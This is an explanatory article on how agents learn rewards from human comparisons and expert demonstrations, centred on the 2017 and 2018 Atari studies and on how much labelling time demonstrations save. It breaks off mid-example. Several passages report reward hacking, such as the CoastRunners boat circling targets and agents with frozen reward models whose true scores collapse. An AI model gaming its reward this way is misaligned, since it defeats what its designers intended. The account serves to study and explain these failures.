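# How much human labelling expert demonstrations save when agents learn rewards from preferences

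## How does an agent learn a reward from comparisons and demonstrations?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that scores each step. For many tasks nobody can write a rule that produces the right numbers, so researchers turn to people. A skilled person can show the agent how to do the task (an expert demonstration), or an annotator can watch two short clips of the agent's own behaviour and pick the better one (a comparison). Each choice is a label, and agents need hundreds or thousands of them. Demonstrations take human time too, but a few of them may spare annotators a good part of their work. Most of the direct evidence on how much work they save comes from old video games.

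### Rewards, and why they are hard to write

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains the basic terms with a rabbit on a two-by-two grid. At each step the rabbit observes its state (the square it stands on), takes an action (a move in some direction) and receives a reward. It moves east for no reward, then north onto a carrot for 10 points, then west onto a hazard for minus 100. This sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards given less weight, is the return. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which here is one that leads the rabbit to the carrot and keeps it off the hazard.

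The agent learns only from the reward numbers, so a mistake in them becomes a mistake in its behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

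Specialists make such mistakes in far simpler settings. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to keep itself fed for as many steps as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. More than half of the experts (53%) wrote a reward whose best policy departed from the task. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds rewards up over time. For instance, if being hungry but not thirsty earns the same reward as being fed, the agent gets the most reward by staying at the water and drinking for ever. The problem persists. In an example from *RDA* (2026), which has a vision-language model draft and revise rewards, a human-designed reward gets a humanoid to reach a box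 but not to deliver it.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a written reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. Their alternative was to learn the reward from comparisons. The basic idea was older, but earlier systems mostly dealt with small problems and with rewards that were simple weighted sums of hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and so brought the method to Atari games and simulated robots. It works as a loop:

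1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy, and the system records the trajectories.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from them, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to an annotator. The annotator answers that the left clip is better, that the right one is, that they tie, or that it is impossible to tell. The system discards the last kind of answer.
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions of how good each moment is until they agree with the labels collected so far.
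4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can, and the loop starts again with the behaviour that results.

In the 2017 system, these steps run side by side. For each Atari game, the first 500 comparisons come from a policy that acts at random, and later labels arrive at a falling rate. These later labels matter because the agent keeps reaching situations that were not in the reward model's training data. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played the same rally over and over.

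Annotators need a moment to understand a scene however short the clip is, so showing them single frames wastes their time. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per label but less per frame watched. As a compromise, Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest clips for which annotators spent most of their time watching rather than working out the scene.

Step 3 needs a link between a reward, which is a number, and a label, which is a choice. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies it. Write $\hat r$ for the predicted reward of one moment and $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of $\hat r$ over a clip $\sigma$. The model sets the probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at

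$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 for the first clip and to 1 for the second. The difference is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, a 73% chance that the annotator picks the first clip. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same answer, since only the difference counts. Chess Elo ratings similarly use the gap between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

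Training then makes the actual labels as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \ln \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \ln \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right],$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs and $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the annotator chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie. In the worked case, a vote for the first clip costs $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. A vote for the second costs 1.31, and that larger penalty pushes the network to lower its estimate of the first clip and raise its estimate of the second. One label cannot reveal which moment in a clip decided the matter. Over many labels, moments that keep turning up in the winning clips acquire a higher predicted reward.

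Annotators also make mistakes, even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random. This moves predictions towards 50%, so 73% becomes 71%. Recent work still uses the underlying formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the methods behind current language models, derives the standard reward model from it, and *RENEW* (2026) uses the same formula and loss to correct an agent's model of its environment.

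In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid the score from the agent and collected 5,500 human labels for each of seven games. The labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The researchers told them to play the game for five minutes and then choose the clip "in which better things happen". For comparison, the researchers also trained some agents with a synthetic oracle, a program that answers each comparison using the game's true score, and others by ordinary reinforcement learning on that score. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It came near that level more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and on Breakout and Space Invaders it improved substantially but never reached it.

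Human labels usually did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Q\*bert, however, the agent with human labels never beat the first level. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the agent trained on the real score, because random driving seldom overtakes a car and annotators gave credit for any progress towards doing so. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

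The simulated robots needed fewer labels, and 700 were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which have no ready-made score. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 900 labels and less than an hour of a person's time, while a reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

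The researchers themselves differed on whether this was already cheap enough. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 labels at about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, their account of the same project for DeepMind, that the number of comparisons, which ranged from several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems. The second view seems safer outside games, because few useful tasks are as easy to judge as a second or two of Pong, which a contractor can assess almost at a glance.

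### Learning from demonstrations

In imitation learning, the agent copies an expert without using a reward. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, turns a recording of the expert into a list of states, each paired with the action the expert took there. Training adjusts the agent's policy $\pi$ to make those actions probable, by minimising the average of $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ over all recorded states $s$ and actions $a$. But a small mistake takes the agent into a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another mistake. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes this as a limitation of every variant of behavioural cloning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in some control problems the errors grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system under control is stable.

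Even a perfect copy would play only as well as the demonstrator. The training objective measures agreement with the demonstrator, and nothing in the recordings separates good moves from mistakes. The main study of how demonstrations and labels combine is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), who consider it impossible to significantly exceed human performance by imitation. In their data, the expert game tester who supplied the demonstrations lost at Pong by eight points on average, so an agent that imitated those games faithfully would lose as well.

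Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded demonstrations to infer what the expert was trying to achieve. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. The agent can apply the inferred reward in states the expert never reached, where it has no expert actions to copy. But many rewards fit any given set of demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Maximum-entropy methods, the most common remedy, choose a reward that accounts for the demonstrations with as few further assumptions as possible.

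The demonstrator's level still limits the agent, because the search starts by assuming that the demonstrator did nearly everything right. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) got past this limit by ranking a set of mediocre demonstrations from worst to best. They then used the same Bradley-Terry loss as above to fit a reward that gives higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total. A single pair of unequal rank is enough to rule out the all-zero reward. The resulting agents often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. In a follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), a program produced the ranking, and the agents still beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. The limit therefore comes from treating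 demonstrations as models of good behaviour, and agents can exceed it when they also learn which behaviour is better, as they do from comparisons.

### What comparisons lack

Ibarz and colleagues give two reasons to use demonstrations even though an agent trained on comparisons can outperform the demonstrator.

One benefit of demonstrations is that they help the agent explore. An agent without them starts by acting at random, which rarely leads anywhere interesting, so its clips are too alike for the annotator to say much about them. This problem is worst in games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Most pairs of clips from these games contain no points, so the synthetic oracle can only return a tie. The agent needs informative labels to improve, but it gets few of them until its behaviour has already improved somewhat. Demonstrations help it past this obstacle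 by taking it to places it would hardly ever reach by chance.

The other reason is that each label carries little information. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, and reaches that maximum only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model correctly gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen, the label conveys 0.84 of a bit on average. At 99%, it conveys less than a tenth of a bit. A label also doesn't show how much better one clip is. A clip worth 10 points against one worth 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100, and the model can learn the difference only from other pairs that happen to fall in between. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison, which makes 720 to 1,200 answers an hour without pauses. Ibarz and colleagues estimate the actual yield at a few hundred bits per person per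 hour. They do not derive this rough figure, but it is about what one would expect after allowing for ties and predictable answers. A demonstration, by contrast, records a choice of action at every step for as long as the expert keeps playing.

The usual way to combine demonstrations and comparisons is to train on demonstrations first and then refine the result with comparisons, as Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) note in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. Ibarz and colleagues did this with their Atari system and reported that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

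## How does the Atari system of 2018 use its demonstrations?

The system uses demonstrations in three ways. It trains the agent's starting policy on them. It also keeps them in the agent's training data for the whole run, with an extra loss that favours the expert's actions. In some experiments, it also uses them to produce more labels for the reward model without taking any of the annotators' time.

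### One training run, step by step

For each game, an expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of play. The recordings range from 10,475 steps for Breakout to 75,472 for Q\*bert, where one step is four frames of the game with the same action throughout. Ibarz and colleagues black out the score on the screen so that the networks cannot read the reward off it. They also hide lost lives and the end of each game from the agent, because Christiano and colleagues had found that such signals give away part of the task. To the agent, the game never ends. The synthetic oracle treats the end of a game as a penalty instead, except in Pong. Training then runs as follows:

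1. The agent trains on the demonstrations alone, for 20,000 batches of 32 steps each.
2. It plays the game with the resulting policy, and the system picks 500 random pairs of clips from its play.
3. The annotator labels the pairs. In some experiments the system also adds automatic labels, each of which assumes that a demonstration clip is better than an agent clip.
4. The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches of 16 pairs.
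5. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, this time with rewards from the reward model.
6. The main loop begins. In each of 500 iterations, the agent plays and trains for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The annotator then labels random clips from that play, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches.

The loop runs for 50 million steps in total, and the label schedule reduces the number of new labels per iteration over the run. The synthetic oracle provides labels immediately, while human annotators labelled a new set of clips about every six hours, or every 12 iterations. At that pace, the loop takes about ten days.

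The agent trains on the demonstrations twice because it has to start before any rewards exist. After the first round, it can roughly imitate the expert, so the annotator's first comparisons don't show random play as they did in the 2017 system. But at step 1 the reward model is untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the part of the agent's training that depends on rewards is mostly noise. Ibarz and colleagues accept this because a little noise helps keep the network from memorising the recordings. By step 5 the reward model has learned from the first labels, and the agent can train on the same recordings again with more meaningful rewards.

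From the original recordings, the system stores only what was on the screen and what the player did, leaving out the game's own rewards. Each time it draws a batch of steps for training, it uses the current reward model to compute their rewards, so old steps never carry outdated rewards even though the reward model changes 500 times during a run.

### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

The agent learns with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), an algorithm from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) by Hester, Vecerik and colleagues. A network takes the current state $s$ (the last four observations of the screen) and estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each of the 18 joystick actions $a$. This Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and the best actions from then on. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it has no separate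 policy network. It moves at random 10% of the time at first and 1% of the time after the first 100,000 steps.

Q-learning improves these estimates by making neighbouring ones consistent. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, then $Q(s,a)$ should equal

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$, the discount on later rewards, is 0.99 in the Atari system. Suppose the reward is 0.1, the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 2, and the current estimate of $Q(s,a)$ is 1.5. The target is 0.1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.08, so the estimate is 0.58 too low and training raises it. The system mixes such one-step targets with targets that add up three steps of reward, which carry information back along a recording faster.

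Q-learning's update rule needs only a record of a state, an action and the state that followed, no matter who chose the action, so Q-learning can easily use recordings of human play. Christiano and colleagues had used A3C on Atari. That algorithm learns from the actions its current policy has just taken, which makes old recordings harder to use.

However, Q-learning goes wrong when it trains on recordings alone. The expert took one action in each state, and nothing in the data shows what the other 17 would have led to. Their Q-values are more or less arbitrary, and some will be far too high. The rule takes the maximum over all actions, so it picks out these inflated values and passes them back to earlier states. An agent that was playing would soon try an overrated action and find out that it was bad, but an agent that trains only on recordings has no way to try it.

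Hester and colleagues deal with this by adding a large-margin loss, which applies only to demonstration steps:

$$J_E = \max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a) \,\right] - Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the action the expert took. The term $\ell(a_E,a)$ is zero for that action and a fixed margin for every other action. Hester and colleagues used a margin of 0.8, and Ibarz and colleagues used 1. The loss is zero only when the estimated value of the expert's action exceeds that of every other action by at least the margin.

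For example, take a state in Pong where the expert moved the paddle up, and consider three actions:

| Action | Q-value | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up (expert) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Down | 2.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Stay | 1.4 | 1 | 2.4 |

The largest sum is 3.3, so the loss is 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. Training lowers the value of "down" and raises that of "up". If "down" falls to 1.7 and "up" rises to 2.8, the sums become 2.7 for "down", 2.8 for "up" and 2.4 for "stay". The expert's action, "up", now has the largest sum, so the loss is zero.

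In the table, "stay" also comes within the margin of the expert's action, but it doesn't affect the loss because "down" breaks the margin by more. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a later version that averages the excess over all actions that break the margin, so it corrects them all at once. Here the average is (1.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.85. This stricter loss did considerably better than the original in block-building tasks with rare rewards and many possible actions.

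DQfD trains the agent on the sum of the margin loss, the Q-learning loss and a small penalty on large network weights. The margin loss alone could teach imitation, but it only ranks actions within a state. The Q-learning loss makes the values of successive states consistent with one another, which the agent needs to keep improving once it starts to play.

When Hester and colleagues removed the margin loss on Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, the agent started at a much lower level and improved more slowly. They also compared DQfD with two simpler methods that had demonstrations but no loss for imitating them. One filled the agent's memory with demonstrations at the start and let new experience replace them. The other kept them and mixed them into every batch. Both did much worse than DQfD and a third method with a different imitation loss. So the agent seems to need explicit training to prefer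 the expert's actions, in addition to having the demonstrations in memory. These tests covered only two games, and the agents trained on the real score. The margin loss may matter more with a learned reward, which is noisier.

### Demonstrations that never leave the memory

Once the main loop starts, the agent's memory holds its latest million steps, from the last ten iterations, and permanently keeps the demonstrations. The demonstrations make up only 1% to 7% of a full memory, depending on the game, so the system draws them more often than their share would suggest.

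The system gives each step a priority, which is roughly the size of the error in the step's Q-value when the system last checked it. Demonstration steps get a bonus of 3. The chance of drawing a step is proportional to the square root of its priority. If a demonstration step and an agent step both have an error of 0.1, their priorities are 3.1 and 0.1, and the system draws the demonstration step about 5.6 times as often.

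Hester and colleagues found that the share of demonstrations in the training batches settled at a nearly constant level in most games but kept growing in the hardest ones, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. They attribute this growth to the agent reaching new screens, where the expert's example becomes useful for the first time. A recording of a long game can therefore guide the agent well after training starts, because it covers places that the starting policy could not reach on its own.

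The drawback is that the agent never stops imitating, even when the expert plays badly. In the reviews that the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, two of the three reviewers questioned this. One worried that poor demonstrations would keep pulling the policy away from the better behaviour that the annotator's labels favoured.

This worry has some force because predicted rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.05. A margin of 1 therefore equals the reward from about 22 consecutive steps at one standard deviation above average, which is nearly a whole clip. In a state that closely resembles one from the recordings, a modest difference in predicted reward is unlikely to outweigh the expert's choice. The agent can still learn to play better than the expert under the margin loss. With the real score as the reward, DQfD beat the best demonstration in 14 of 42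 games, including Pong, where the expert never won a game. Ibarz and colleagues also tried phasing out the margin loss during training, which helped in some games and hurt in others.

In the main experiments, the agents have either both the starting policy and the permanent demonstrations or neither, so the results cannot show how much of the label saving comes from a good start and how much from continued imitation.

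The reliance on recordings also makes the system fragile. Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that the black box over the score was slightly out of place in the demonstrations compared with the agent's own screen. This invisible difference reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations. They tried to make the agent more robust with added noise and stronger regularisation, but every attempt hurt performance significantly. The problem is easy to fix on a screen once noticed. It would be harder to fix on a physical robot, since a camera seldom sees exactly the same scene during the demonstration and afterwards.

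### How the automatic labels work

The demonstrations have so far shaped only the agent's choice of actions. Automatic labels use them to train the reward model too.

When the annotator compares two clips of the agent's early play, the system also pairs each of them with a clip drawn at random from the demonstrations and marks the demonstration clip as better. Each initial pair that the annotator judges therefore adds two labels that need no human work. With the usual 500 pairs, the reward model starts training on 1,500 labels, 1,000 of them automatic.

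The system makes no automatic labels after this point, but it keeps the ones it has. By the end of a run with the full 6,800 annotator labels, 1,000 of the 7,800 labels are automatic, or 13%. Shorter schedules have proportionally fewer automatic labels, so the share stays the same. Ibarz and colleagues leave automatic labels out of their label counts, which is reasonable because making them takes no human time beyond that already spent on the demonstrations.

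Without automatic labels, the reward model trains only on clips of the agent, but it must also supply rewards for the demonstrations, both at step 5 and whenever a batch includes a demonstration step. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, the expert gets much further than the agent, so the model has to predict rewards for scenes unlike any in its training data. Automatic labels add some of those scenes to the training data and train the model to rate them highly.

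These labels can also be wrong. A random clip from the demonstrations may show the expert waiting or losing a life while the agent happens to score, but the label still favours the expert. Such errors matter least at the beginning of training, when the agent is usually much weaker than the expert, which is a good reason to use these labels only then. Throughout training, Brown and colleagues' 2025 method instead ranks demonstrations above everything the agent does.

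Ibarz and colleagues point out that their automatic labels are closely related to generative adversarial imitation learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In that method, one network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. A reward model trained only on automatic labels would similarly measure how much a scene looks like expert play, so the expert's level would again limit the agent. Only the annotator compares the agent's own clips with each other.

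### The reward model

The reward model has the same design as in the 2017 system. Like the agent, it takes four stacked greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels as input. Four convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, feed a layer of 64 units, which outputs the predicted reward as a single number. The model doesn't receive the agent's action. Ibarz and colleagues say they left the action out because adding it did not improve performance.

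The greatest danger is overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data and then predicts badly on new data. The full schedule provides only a few thousand labels, and at step 4 there are 500, or 1,500 with the automatic ones. The system sets aside 37% of them for checking. Training uses 50,000 batches of 16 pairs, or 800,000 presentations, so the model trains on each remaining pair about 2,500 times, or 840 times with automatic labels.

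The system takes several steps to keep the model from memorising its training labels. It strengthens a penalty on large network weights if the model's loss on labels set aside from training is more than 50% higher than its loss on the training labels, and relaxes the penalty if the difference is less than 10%. Another penalty keeps the predicted rewards small. The system also adds random noise to the images and uses dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training.

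The system also benefits from an assumption kept from the 2017 system, that one answer in ten is random. This changes the model's probability $\hat P$ to $0.9\hat P + 0.05$, which always lies between 5% and 95%. Suppose the model gives one clip a 99.99% probability of being preferred and the label favours the other. Without the correction, the loss on that label would be $-\ln 0.0001$, or 9.2, and the model would have to change a great deal to fit what may be a mistake. With the correction, the loss is at most $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0. This cap should also reduce the effect of wrong automatic labels.

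Finally, the system rescales the predicted rewards, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of its rewards and comparisons don't determine that scale. Every 100,000 steps, the system shifts and scales the model's output to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over all the labelled clips. If the raw outputs have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, for instance, a raw output of 5 becomes a reward of 0.05. Ibarz and colleagues chose the standard deviation by experiment and describe it as important for stable training. Christiano and colleagues had used the same value, which let them keep the learning settings that already worked with the real score.

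### Variants that failed

Ibarz and colleagues list several other ideas for making better use of the labels or the demonstrations. Most failed, and some later succeeded elsewhere.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried having annotators compare pairs of demonstration clips. This would have taught the reward model about parts of the game that the agent had not reached, using real judgements instead of the blanket assumption behind automatic labels. Performance did not change. They do not explain why, but perhaps two clips of competent play seldom differ in ways that matter to an agent still making basic mistakes.

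The researchers also tried having the agent and the reward model share part of their networks. Both learn from scratch to interpret the same images, so sharing should have avoided duplicate learning, but it made training unstable. Copying the agent's weights into the reward model did too. Reusing layers from a network trained on small photographs was more stable, but it reduced the number of labels needed only slightly, and only in a few games.

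Sharing one network has since worked for language models. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model both to answer instructions and to judge answers. It scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, against 42.24 for a system with a separate reward model, and it also judged answers better. One likely reason for the difference from Atari is that a language model can already process text well before this training begins, whereas the Atari networks were still learning to interpret the screen.

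Ibarz and colleagues also tried semi-supervised learning, since the agent produces millions of unlabelled frames and methods from image recognition can learn from unlabelled pictures alongside a few labelled ones. The leading method of the time brought little improvement and made training less stable. They could not tell whether it was unsuited to Atari graphics or whether reward learning itself was the obstacle. Reward learning may be difficult for these methods because they rely on similar pictures having similar answers, and two frames can look almost the same even when the ball has passed the paddle in only one of them.

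Later work suggests that reward learning in general is not the obstacle. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used the reward model to label new pairs of clips, keeping only labels predicted with at least 99% confidence. It also cut the labelled clips to slightly different lengths and positions, assuming that an annotator's preference would stay the same. When a simulated robot arm had to open a window, 400 synthetic labels were enough to match an agent trained on the true reward, while the system *SURF* built on had needed 2,500. The method also worked from camera images. But these were all simulated robot tasks, where small movements tend to change the reward only a little, so the results don't resolve the doubt about Atari.

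The last idea was to choose the comparisons more carefully. Christiano and colleagues had trained three reward models, drawn ten times as many pairs as they needed, and shown annotators the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In their tests, this sometimes gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit, and because several models also took longer to update, they went back to one model and randomly chosen clips.

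More recent results are slightly more favourable. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that picking the most uncertain pairs was consistently better than random selection on a simulated running robot, but only by a small margin, and the length of the clips made more difference. *UBP2* (2026) tries to improve selection by ranking candidate pairs from the agent's entire stored experience, favouring those that are both uncertain and likely to show good behaviour.

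## How are labelling budgets set, and how is human time counted?

Whether demonstrations halve the human time depends on which hours one counts and which runs one compares. Ibarz and colleagues decided before each run how many labels the agent would get and when. They measured human effort mostly in labels and converted it to hours only in an appendix. The saving depends on these choices and on how much human effort a demonstration takes, which varies greatly between games, robots and language models.

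### The four label schedules

The full label schedule provides 6,800 labels. Ibarz and colleagues also tested schedules with half, a quarter or a sixth as many. Each schedule starts with a batch of labels on the agent's first attempts and spreads the rest over the 500 iterations of the main loop.

| Total labels | Initial batch | Later labels | New labels in the first iteration | New labels in the last iteration |
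|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 500 | 6,300 | 52 | 4.8 |
| 3,400 | 250 | 3,150 | 26 | 2.4 |
| 1,700 | 125 | 1,575 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 1,133 | 83 | 1,050 | 9 | 0.8 |

The last two columns follow from the rule for the later labels. Their rate falls roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps the agent has taken. This fraction is 1 at the start, ½ after 5 million steps and 1/11 at the end of the run, after 50 million. Its sum over all the steps is about 5,000,000 × ln 11, or 12 million. To distribute 6,300 labels, the system therefore starts at 6,300 divided by 12 million labels per step, which is about 52 per iteration of 100,000 steps. By the last iteration the rate has dropped to about 5.

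The share of later labels that the system has collected by step $T$ is

$$\frac{\ln(1 + T/5{,}000{,}000)}{\ln 11}.$$

Half of the later labels arrive in the first 23% of the run, by about 11.6 million steps, when $1 + T/5{,}000{,}000$ equals the square root of 11. Only 8% arrive in the last 10 million steps.

All four schedules cover the same 50 million steps, so a run with 3,400 labels is a separate run with sparser labels, not the first half of a run with 6,800. Because the amount of training is constant, differences between the schedules come from the labels alone. The schedules don't adjust to progress, so an agent that has already mastered Pong keeps receiving labels at the planned rate.

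Even under the full schedule of 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips, the annotator sees at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the steps the agent takes in the main loop.

### Why the system spreads labels over training

Collecting all the labels first and training the reward model once would be simpler, but this had worked badly on Pong for Christiano and colleagues. Ibarz and colleagues tested a more favourable version, in which the fixed reward model was already good. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run with the full schedule and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

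The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. At some point in training, the agent found behaviour that the reward model rated highly but that did not earn points. From then on, the predicted reward rose steeply while the true score collapsed. This is the same kind of failure as the boat circling in the lagoon, except that the faulty reward came from a network instead of a programmer.

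The frozen reward models had been trained on all 6,800 labels, and the original agents had done well with these models. But the labels covered the original agents' behaviour, and a new agent takes a different path through the game. When labelling continues, clips of the new trick soon appear among the comparisons, the annotator marks them as worse, and training on those labels corrects the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues did see the score drop temporarily while predicted reward rose during normal training, especially when they added errors to the labels, but the problem persisted only with frozen models.

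They attribute some of the loopholes to timing. The learned rewards generally matched the game's score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so the model often gave the right total reward but at slightly the wrong moments. For example, if the model rewards the agent just before it picks up a key, the agent may do best by hovering next to the key and never touching it.

The experiment supports continued labelling, but it compares a falling supply of labels with none, so it cannot show whether five labels an iteration at the end are too many or too few. Ibarz and colleagues do not explain why they chose this rate of decline. Presumably early labels are more useful because the agent's behaviour changes fastest then, and a few are enough later to catch new ways of exploiting the learned reward.

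This also limits what demonstrations can save. An expert's recordings contain no examples of an agent exploiting its reward model, so they can't replace the labels that correct such behaviour. Demonstrations seem more likely to replace early labels, which teach the reward model what competent play looks like.

### From labels and recordings to hours

To add up labels and demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues convert both to time. They assume that an annotator gives 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds, and that the expert plays at normal speed, which is 15 steps a second. With $L$ labels and $D$ recorded steps, the human time in hours is

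$$H = \frac{L}{750} + \frac{D}{54{,}000}.$$

The four schedules then take 9.1, 4.5, 2.3 and 1.5 hours of labelling. Since the expert plays 72 steps in the time of one label, dividing the length of a recording by 72 gives its cost in labels:

| Game | Recorded steps | Minutes of play | Labels in the same time | Share of 6,800 labels | Share of 1,133 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 10,475 | 12 | 145 | 2% | 13% |
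| Private Eye | 10,899 | 12 | 151 | 2% | 13% |
| Pong | 17,719 | 20 | 246 | 4% | 22% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 17,949 | 20 | 249 | 4% | 22% |
| Hero | 32,907 | 37 | 457 | 7% | 40% |
| BeamRider | 38,665 | 43 | 537 | 8% | 47% |
| Enduro | 42,058 | 47 | 584 | 9% | 52% |
| Seaquest | 57,453 | 64 | 798 | 12% | 70% |
| Q\*bert | 75,472 | 84 | 1,048 | 15% | 93% |

The demonstrations take little time in every game compared with the full labelling schedule. Compared with the shortest schedule, they take a lot of time in some games, and in Q\*bert they take almost as long as the labelling itself. Much of the difference between games comes from how long the expert survived. An average recorded game lasted 17 minutes in Q\*bert, enough time to give 210 labels, and little more than a minute in Breakout, enough for 16.

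The exchange rate between demonstrations and labels depends on labelling speed, and 750 labels an hour is near the slow end of the range for Christiano and colleagues' contractors. At 1,200 an hour, the top of that range, the full schedule would take 5.7 hours instead of 9.1, and the Q\*bert recordings would take as much time as 1,677 labels. The faster people label, the more labels a demonstration has to replace before it saves time overall.

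Most of these hours are also hypothetical. A synthetic oracle gave the labels in most of the experiments, and the hours are an estimate of how long a person would have taken to give as many.

For demonstrations, the formula counts only the minutes in the final recordings. It leaves out the time the expert spent becoming good at each game, the search for such a person, and any discarded takes. It also leaves out pay, and an hour of the game tester's time probably cost more than an hour of a contractor's. Ibarz and colleagues point out that demonstrating a task requires knowing how to do it, whereas judging it requires only recognising a good result. They could leave all this out because Hester and colleagues had already collected the recordings for their own study, but somebody starting on a new task could not.

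The count of labelling time is also incomplete. It leaves out the time annotators spend on pairs they cannot compare, which yield no label, and the need for annotators to be available throughout the run. With a batch every 12 iterations, the full schedule needs about 42 sessions over ten days. By the schedule's formula, the sessions shrink from about 565 labels, or 45 minutes, to 58 labels, or less than five minutes. In the last sessions, getting started may well take longer than the labelling.

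These omissions partly offset one another, but those for the demonstrations are probably larger, at least for tasks that take a long time to learn. The hours in the table are best read as a lower bound on the human time the demonstrations took.

### Three ways to compare budgets

With these numbers, one can measure the benefit of demonstrations in three ways:

- **Score at equal labels:** how much better does the agent play with demonstrations if the number of labels stays the same?
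- **Labels for equal score:** how many fewer labels does it need to reach the same score?
- **Score at equal human hours:** how much better does it play if the time for the demonstrations comes out of the labelling budget?

The answers can differ widely even for a single game. Take an invented game in which an agent without demonstrations reaches a score of

$$S(n) = \frac{100\,n}{n + 1{,}700}$$

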